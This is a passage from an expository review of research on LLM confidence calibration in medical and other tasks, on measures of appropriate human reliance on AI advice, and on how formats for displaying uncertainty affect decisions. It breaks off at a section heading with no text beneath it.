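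Stated confidence used to be a poor guide to whether a model's answer was right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models typically stated confidence of 90% or more, whether or not they were right. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study excluded Claude and Gemini because their developers didn't provide token probabilities.

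Newer models often state their confidence more accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions each. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.13 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 gave more correct answers than Claude but was more overconfident. On general questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models had better Brier scores than its human tester, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

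Accurate confidence on one task doesn't carry over to another. Across the six models, the average ECE was 0.04 for questions about skin and 0.14 for social and preventive medicine. But *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheaper models on photographs of skin that patients had taken themselves. The models' confidence ratings were too high and had little to do with how difficult the case was.

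Exam questions also always include a right answer among the options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced that answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 was right on 83% of the original questions, with an average confidence of 81%. On the altered questions it chose a wrong answer 81% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 69%. The test is a little unfair, because the questions contained as much information as before and lacked only the right answer. Picking the next best option was therefore not entirely unreasonable, but 69% confidence in it was still far too high.

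They also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and they count it as a failure that the models' confidence hardly changed. That seems too harsh, because the details were all still there and the models' accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence figures would have made it less well calibrated.

Agreement across samples is often a better guide than stated confidence, at least for images. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, put 94 multiple-choice cases to four models 20 times each. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of samples that chose an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 samples choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 48%. The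 ECE for each method was:

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Share of samples that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

GPT-5's stated confidence was much worse here than on Boie's exam questions. The combined score looks best, but multiplying two numbers below 100% always gives a lower one, which is bound to help when a model is overconfident. Han and colleagues also devised the score on the same 94 cases they tested it on. For Gemini, agreement between repeated answers was clearly more informative than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.53. Measuring agreement is slow, however. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to give one answer and almost half an hour to give 20, although about ten seemed to be enough.

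The two alternatives to stated confidence, token probability and agreement between repeated answers, have weaknesses that medicine makes worse. Ren and colleagues show a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The first piece, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the rest of the term was then almost certain to follow, so the average token probability was 75%. Agreement can also mislead when a model is given only a fever, because it may answer "flu" every time if flu is common in its training data, even though a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of 27 methods, plain stated confidence was among those that rose most consistently as the model received more information about the patient, but it was poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses on cases taken from licensing exams.

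A model's confidence in its answer is also different from a patient's risk. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two older open models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Both token probabilities and stated percentages ranked patients about as well as chance, and a conventional classifier trained on the same records did much better. A newer model had a related weakness in *TRIAGE* (2026). When it estimated patients' risk of dying in hospital without reasoning first, 75% of its answers were one of seven values. To estimate a patient's risk, a hospital is better off using a predictive model it can check and recalibrate, and it can still use an LLM to put the result into words.

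### When the figure changes the decision

An error of 20 points can be harmless, and an error of six can lead to the wrong operation. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the reasoning. Let *B* be how much better a patient with the disease does with treatment than without it, and *H* how much worse a patient without the disease does. Treatment is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when:

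$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 9, the threshold is 10%. A rise in the probability from 6% to 12% then changes the decision, but a rise from 60% to 80% does not, because the physician should treat in either case. The ECE counts an error of a given size the same at any probability, so a hospital that plans to use a threshold should check calibration near it in particular.

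*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%. Two surgeons could therefore agree that a patient's risk is 20% and justifiably choose different operations, provided each can explain how they weighed the harms. The patient may weigh those harms differently again. Some decisions have more than two options, so a rise in estimated risk from 60% to 80% might matter if a riskier treatment has a higher threshold.

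Stock orders follow similar logic. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs 8 and each unsold unit costs 2. It is worth ordering one more unit as long as the chance of selling it, times 8, exceeds the chance of being left with it, times 2. The two are equal when the chance of selling the unit is 20%, because 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2. The planner should therefore order up to the 80th percentile of demand:

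$$\frac{8}{8+2}=0.8$$

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the 80th percentile is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 units. A planner who sees only the forecast of 100 and orders that amount will pay an average of about 80 per period for shortages and leftovers, compared with 56 for an order of 117.

Any change in the spread also changes the best order, while a treatment decision changes only when the probability crosses the threshold. If the standard deviation is really 40, the planner should order about 134 units, even though the forecast is still 100.

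## How is calibrated reliance measured?

Even an accurate confidence figure does little good if people follow the system at the wrong times. Calibrated reliance means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Researchers usually call it "appropriate reliance", a term that *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes is not well defined. Any measure of it starts from the four things that can happen to a recommendation:

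| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision, if there are only two options |

Suppose three radiologists check the same 100 X-rays for a fracture, with recommendations from an AI that is right on 80 of them. The answer is yes or no, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

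| Radiologist | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| C | 60 | 16 | 76 |

C over-relies least but makes the fewest correct decisions. Compared with A, who follows every recommendation, C corrects 16 of the AI's mistakes but adds 20 new ones. But counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, C does best of the three.

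Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate what accuracy is possible at each rate of following AI advice. Nobody who rejects 40 or more of these 100 recommendations can beat the AI, because at most 20 of the rejections can be correct. The paper also shows that accuracy can hide how people use the advice. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow a random half of its advice are right 50% of the time. Suppose one explanation of the AI's advice leads them to follow only 30% of it, all correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although the second explanation has made people worse at choosing what to reject.

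### What the person thought first

Radiologist B followed ten wrong recommendations, but some of them may only have confirmed what B already believed. To find out, researchers have to record B's answer before showing the advice. Suppose B was right about 70 of the X-rays at first:

| | B's first answer was right | B's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 58 cases, B keeps the answer in all | 22 cases, B switches in 14 |
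| AI is wrong | 12 cases, B keeps the answer in 10 | 8 cases, B keeps the answer in all |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two ratios for the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who was wrong switches to right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who was right keeps their answer against wrong advice. For B:

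$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{14}{22}\approx 64\%\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{10}{12}\approx 83\%$$

B gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice only twice. In the other eight cases, B would have made the mistake anyway. B's over-reliance is therefore 50% if we count all the wrong advice B followed (10 of 20), and 17% if we count only the right answers B gave up (2 of 12). The higher figure is more relevant to patients, who are harmed either way, and the lower one is a better measure of the advice's influence.

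*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Ten counted all the wrong advice that people followed, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. This scheme classifies switching from a wrong answer to correct advice as "beneficial over-reliance", which almost all other researchers would call avoiding under-reliance. Readers comparing figures from different studies therefore need to check how each study counted over-reliance.

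Neither ratio means much alone, because Radiologist A, who always follows the AI, has a RAIR of 100% but an RSR of 0%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so a study could have presented these explanations as a clear success by reporting only RAIR, or as a clear failure by reporting only RSR.

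People seem to stick with their first answers too often when an AI disagrees with them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people and the AI disagreed, people switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. People ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of those 34, so they would have done better by always switching.

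Some of this stubbornness may come from how researchers measure it. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect this lowered RAIR in their experiment. They also cite research in which answering first reduced over-reliance. On a ward, a CHARTwatch alert may arrive before the nurse has formed an opinion about the patient, so an experiment that asks for an opinion first probably underestimates how much the alert would sway the nurse.

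Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 recorded a first answer before showing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the task and the advice together, as many do at work. With that design, researchers can't know what a person would have answered alone in any particular case, but they can estimate it, for instance from the answers of people who worked without AI.

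### Following too much or following the wrong advice

A person can make poor use of advice because they can't tell good from bad, or because they accept too much or too little of it overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each problem its own number:

$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Z(H)+Z(F)\bigr]$$

*H* is the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and *F* is the share of wrong recommendations that they follow. *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A negative *c* means the person generally tends to accept recommendations, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject them.

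Radiologist B has a *d′* of 1.28 and a *c* of −0.64. C has a *d′* of 1.52 and a *c* of 0.08. C is therefore the better judge of advice, despite making fewer correct decisions. C's mistake is to be about as ready to reject as to accept, when the AI is right four times out of five. With the same ability and a greater readiness to accept, C could get about 85 right, more than B. A course on spotting AI errors would be the wrong remedy for C, who mainly needs to know how accurate the AI is. (These figures assume that right and wrong advice make impressions that follow bell curves of equal width.)

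*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies the same formulas to the task instead of the advice. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with and without AI, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there. In a hospital, a shift like this could mean fewer missed diagnoses and more false alarms, and a comparison of overall accuracy might not reveal it.

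### Comparison with the best possible user

B got 82 right, but that count doesn't show how many B could have got right with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal user who knows how often the AI and the human are right in each kind of case.

B and the AI disagreed about 34 X-rays. Suppose 20 of these were sharp and the AI was right about all of them, while the other 14 were blurred and the AI was right about only two. The calculation then goes as follows:

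1. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI (80 right) or always keeping the first answer (70 right). Here it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal user's result. This user switches on the 20 sharp images and keeps B's answer on the blurred ones, and gets 90 right.
3. B switched 16 times. An ideal user limited to 16 switches would make them all on sharp images and get 86 right.

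B falls eight short of the benchmark. Four of the eight are reliance loss, because B switched too rarely, and four are discrimination loss, because B switched in the wrong cases. By this definition B under-relies on the AI, even though B followed ten wrong recommendations. This is sensible because the definition depends on B's overall policy, not on how each decision turned out.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment with questions from a law school admission test. They found that nearly all of the lost performance came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely, but following the AI slightly too often accounted for very little of the loss. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal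 user would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. We can't learn much from such an experiment about whether people and AI work well together.

The benchmark depends on how finely researchers sort the cases. If every X-ray is its own category, the ideal user always knows whether the human or the AI was right, so the real user's discrimination looks worse than it was. Guo and colleagues treated each case as its own category in their main analysis, but they report the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases.

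*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. For an adviser, the relevant value is how much its information adds to what the person already knows. For example, an AI that is excellent at reading sharp images adds little for a radiologist who is also excellent at reading them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses this approach to look for information in the AI's output that people leave unused, and for information people have that the AI leaves unused.

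### Why trust, acceptance and confidence are poor substitutes

Trust questionnaires are easy to run, but they predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores explained about 18% of the variation in how readily people followed AI advice. Even scores that predicted this perfectly wouldn't show whether people followed the right advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely both to switch to right advice and to give up right answers. Explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the improvement.

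Acceptance rates measure behaviour, but they give radiologist A a perfect score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one of the car's photos and one of its specifications. People followed the AI's advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. A company that evaluated this display by acceptance would have counted it as a success, even though people were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

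Decision confidence has a similar problem. In the eight cases where B and the AI made the same mistake, the AI's agreement would probably have made B more confident. Schemmer and colleagues found only a weak link between a rise in confidence after the advice and switching to correct advice, and they found no link between a rise in confidence and keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

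### When nobody knows whether the advice was right

All of these measures except trust, acceptance and confidence require someone to know the right answer. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, but doing so often makes the experiment less realistic. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people and seven used a simulated AI.

In the workplace, the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. A physician who admits a patient doesn't find out whether the patient would have been fine at home. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the selective labels problem and partly address it by randomising which cases come with a recommendation.

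Suppose a hospital does this with 2,000 patients, half of them in each group:

| | Sent home | Came to harm at home | Stayed well at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendation | 700 | 40 | 660 |
| With recommendation | 720 | 30 | 690 |

The hospital doesn't know how many of the admitted patients would have stayed well at home. But because it assigned patients at random, each group should contain about the same number of such patients. With the recommendation, physicians sent 30 more of them home, so they admitted 30 fewer needlessly. They also sent home ten fewer patients who came to harm. The recommendation therefore prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 patients, although the total number of mistakes in each group is still unknown. This estimate is valid only if the recommendation affects patients solely through the physician's decision. It would be wrong if, for example, patients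 heard that the AI had rated them low-risk and then ignored new symptoms.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often when its recommendation was shown, but did not make fewer mistakes. The method can establish whether recommendations help overall, but it can't sort each one into the four outcomes because the right answer is still unknown for many cases.

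Few stock orders are simply right or wrong, but researchers can measure how far a planner moves towards the advice, called the weight of advice. A planner who intended to order 200 units, sees a recommendation of 300 and orders 250 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Whether that was too much or too little depends on demand and costs. For example, each missing unit might cost 8 and each unsold unit 2. If demand turns out to be 280, the order of 250 costs 240, while following the recommendation would have cost 40.

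But the store sold out at 250, so the company knows only that demand was at least 250. If demand was exactly 250, the planner was right and following the recommendation would have cost 100. If the planner had ordered 300, 20 units would have been left over, and the company would know that demand was 280.

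## How is confidence shown, and do people read it correctly?

A confidence figure may be well calibrated and still be useless to the person who sees it, because they misread it or don't know what to do with it. Developers can show the same estimate as a number, a word, a colour or a picture, and each format leaves something out:

| Format | Example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% chance of pneumonia" | Which group of cases the 80% refers to |
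| Natural frequency | "8 in 10 patients with these findings have pneumonia" | How closely this patient resembles them |
| Words | "Pneumonia is likely" | The probability, which readers have to guess |
| Coloured band | A red icon beside the patient's name | Where red begins, and how the patients in it differ |
| Prediction interval | "61 to 139 units" | Which values in the range are more likely |
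| Set of candidates | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | Which of the two is more likely |
| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots spread over the possible sales | How extreme the rarest outcomes could be |
| No recommendation | "Not confident enough to advise" | What the system would have recommended |

Words and colours are quick to read but easy to misunderstand. Fewer than a third of high-risk results from both CHARTwatch and eCARTv5 came before a deterioration, so a nurse who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably deteriorate" is misreading them.

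The choice between an interval and a quantile dot plot matters when somebody has to decide on an amount. In the earlier example, the planner's best order was the 80th percentile of demand, about 117 units. The planner can't find that percentile from the 95% interval, 61 to 139, without knowing the shape of the distribution. In a dot plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, and the dots pile up where sales are most likely. The planner counts 16 dots from the left, which makes 80%, and orders enough to cover them.

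Sets of candidate diagnoses similarly leave out how likely each diagnosis is. Suppose a model gives one patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure and 12% of a blood clot in the lung, and another patient 32%, 31% and 30%. A 90% set could list the same three conditions for both. A physician who knows the probabilities can compare them with a treatment threshold, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that how best to use a set is not fully defined. The set does make clear that several diagnoses fit the evidence, which a single top answer with a percentage may not.

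A system that withholds a recommendation when it is unsure keeps people from following a weak one, but a busy nurse may take the missing recommendation to mean that nothing is wrong. Whether withholding improves decisions also depends on how well people handle those cases on their own, which is often the harder part to establish.

### Ward managers reading a forecast

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested prediction intervals with 16 intended users at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The participants tried a prototype that forecasts how much nursing care each shift will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent.

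One version showed each forecast as a line. A second added a lighter band around the line, a 95% prediction interval, with an info button explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. The participants used all three and answered questions about an 11-day period. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a person names all the right days and no others, and 0 if they name none of the right ones:

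| Question | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The scores in the first row are a little less impressive than they look, because the software highlighted the days that needed action. Still, participants read the forecasts fairly well and had trouble only with the uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. This mistake is easy to make because the highest point is what matters on most charts a ward manager sees, and people made it even after reading the explanation behind the info button.

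The bands also made people less sure of their decisions. Average decision confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. With past results added it was 4.44, which didn't differ significantly from either. A planner perhaps ought to feel less sure when a forecast is uncertain, so the drop isn't obviously the drawback that Rollwagen and colleagues take it to be. But these planners mostly couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so their doubt can't have matched the actual uncertainty well. Their confidence also had no significant relation to how well they answered.

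Several participants didn't see how they were supposed to use the information. One experienced planner said that being told the program was uncertain was not much use, but also said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. None of the questions involved that kind of decision. The study therefore shows that people misread the bands, but not whether a planner who read them correctly would produce a better schedule.

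Sixteen people at one hospital are too few for precise figures. Rollwagen and colleagues also made the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so intervals from a real model might be easier or harder to read. They suggest replacing the intervals with colour-coded categories or a written warning when uncertainty passes a certain level, together with a suggested response. A message such as "Absences hard to predict on Friday, consider one extra nurse" would be easier to act on, but nobody has yet tested it on these planners.

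### Reasons for changing a shift

In the second half of the study, the same 16 people saw six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. They did this twice, once with a short reason under each suggestion ("reduction of overstaffing") and once without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Decision confidence hardly differed either, at 5.75 with reasons and 5.69 without.

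Most participants nevertheless liked the reasons, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants did look at the reasons. When reasons were on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured participants and partly replaced checking the plan. That would be worrying, because a reason like "reduction of overstaffing" doesn't help anyone notice that the nurse in question is the only one on the shift with a certain qualification.

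The evidence for this is only suggestive. Additional text takes time to read, which leaves a smaller share of time for everything else. The researchers also counted how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they accepted the right ones, so the reasons could have changed which suggestions people accepted without changing the total.

### Does a confidence figure change which advice people follow?

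Showing an AI's confidence can help people judge when to rely on it, but this doesn't always lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

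The workers who saw this figure chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the AI about equally often at every confidence level. So people read the figure correctly and acted on it, but their final answers were no more accurate. The AI was right in about 75% of cases and the workers, by themselves, in about 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, so rejecting its low-confidence answers didn't help.

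The same comparison determines whether a system should withhold its low-confidence recommendations. Suppose the system is right in 55 of the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest. If people working alone get 65 of these right, withholding the recommendations gains up to ten correct decisions. If they get 50 right, which would be closer to the pattern in this experiment, withholding them loses five.

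*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compares formats for showing an AI's confidence. Fifty people without medical training judged whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI judged 12 of the photographs correctly. Each group saw its answers with either no confidence figure, an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a frequency. Only the frequency group switched to the AI's answer more readily when its confidence was higher.

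This result favours frequencies, but the frequency wording was unusual. The percentage group saw a confidence of 72%, while the frequency group read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, of which 51 would actually be benign. The second number is roughly the confidence squared, which exaggerates differences. Confidence levels of 90% and 60% become 81 and 36, so a gap of 30 points grows to 45. People may have responded to the larger gap rather than to the frequency format. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their simpler "out of 10" format with a percentage, but their study is better evidence that people can use frequencies.

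None of the formats significantly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had first been right, they gave up the right answer in 44% of cases with no figure, 50% with the uncalibrated percentage, 61% with the calibrated one and 57% with the frequency. This is probably because nearly all the chances to over-rely came from photographs where the confidence figure encouraged people to follow the AI. The AI made three mistakes. Its original confidence was 94% in one and 82% in another, and most participants had first judged both photographs correctly. Its confidence was low only for the third, which 88% of participants also got wrong. Even a calibrated AI can make some confident mistakes, and no format for showing confidence can warn people about them.

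Clinicians have more knowledge with which to judge an AI's output. *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner et al., 2020) compared several ways of presenting that output to them, including a probability for each possible diagnosis and a set of similar images. The trade outlet HealthExec reports that 302 physicians from 41 countries took part, including 169 dermatologists. Probabilities helped more than similar images, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

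*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a newer test of the same kind of display. Forty-one clinicians identified skin lesions with 69% accuracy without help and 80% when they saw the AI's probabilities for seven diagnoses. The least skilled gained most. The AI alone reached 81%, so the clinicians as a group did not measurably improve on it. Since the probabilities also show which diagnosis the AI favours, the clinicians may have improved mainly because they knew its answer, rather than how sure it was.

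There is better evidence that the size of a set of candidates is informative. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people who received conformal sets, which are short for easy cases and long for difficult ones, were more accurate than people who received fixed-size sets with the same coverage. The paper criticises an earlier test that used hand-picked images, some chosen because the AI's top answer was wrong. That choice favours any display with more than one answer. Other researchers have proposed making people choose from the set, which guards against wild guesses but prevents an expert from naming the right diagnosis when the set omits it.

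### Does it help to know where the uncertainty comes from?

A predicted range may be wide because the outcome varies or because the model has seen few similar cases. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people treat the two differently. In the first of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimates. Half learned that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. All 80 had passed a test on what this meant.

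Both groups moved less towards the AI's estimate when the range was wide, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Their first estimates mattered more. People whose first estimate was already inside the AI's range moved much less towards its middle, which seems reasonable, since the range gave them no strong reason to change.

In the second experiment, another 80 people saw a range that reflected both kinds of uncertainty. Half of them also saw each kind graded from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was almost the same, 0.45 with the grades and 0.48 without. But people who saw the grades more often rejected the advice altogether when uncertainty was high. For gaps in knowledge, this result fell just short of significance. When both grades were "very high", the median person ignored the AI completely.

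It isn't clear that this brought their estimates any closer to the true price. The words were also relative. "Very high" meant the top quarter of cases for that kind of uncertainty, so a reader could take it to mean a large error even if the AI was generally precise.

Unlike Holstein and colleagues, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2025), in *Layers of Uncertainty*, found a difference between types of uncertainty. Among 240 people predicting health insurance costs, uncertainty from variation in the data affected trust more than uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge. This is a bit odd, because gaps in knowledge are a better reason to doubt the model. These experiments may also miss the benefit of showing uncertainty, because people estimating prices and costs could not order another test or ask a specialist.

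### When people look at something else

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. Each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence percentage and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. One researcher, who knew such tournaments well, watched the recordings and noted what the teams mentioned when they revised their answers.

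Teams relied on agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on confidence figures in 2.2%. When they did go by the confidence figure, they were right 52.3% of the time, so ignoring it was sensible. Different people had built the 16 systems, and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. On one question about the periodic table, a system that answered "carbon" with 93% confidence was wrong, and one that answered "nitrogen" with 87% was right. A hospital that buys an X-ray tool from one company and a sepsis alert from another could easily have the same problem.

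Players did use agreement between the systems as a signal. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the systems disagreed and only one was right. But agreement could also mislead teams, which failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases when one of the systems repeated their wrong answer. The systems ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study was also observational, so it can't establish what players would have done with well-calibrated percentages.

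People may prefer to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers saw an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true, a certainty percentage and two documents that the verdict was based on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or call for more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was certain or not and whether it was right or wrong. Some also received an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. People found explanations helpful too, mainly when the AI was right or very confident. A physician who sees a low percentage can be more careful, but seeing which laboratory result doesn't fit the diagnosis gives them something to investigate. Nine of the 16 participants in the nurse-scheduling study also wanted to know the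 reasons behind the forecasts.

### What readers infer from a language model's wording

An LLM usually gives no confidence figure unless asked, so readers have to judge its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Participants read a question and an LLM's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

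The internal confidence of three models from OpenAI and Google distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the readers.

Readers were also too confident about the multiple-choice answers, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues spread them roughly evenly over levels of model confidence, with fewer at the very lowest level, instead of picking them at random, and the two models were right only 55% and 50% of the time. A reader who expected an LLM to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy however it phrased its answers. That expectation can't explain the low AUROC, though, because a reader who was too confident about everything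 could still have given correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length. Readers' confidence rose with the certainty expressed, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A"). For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the bare statement about nine. Physicians may therefore find a diagnosis more convincing partly because its justification is detailed.

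Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by analysing only the cases in which it did. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM answered about 39% of the same questions correctly. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A physician who reads "I am not sure" can examine the patient again or call a colleague, so wording that matches the model's confidence might help more in a hospital than it did in these experiments.

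### Buses and icy roads

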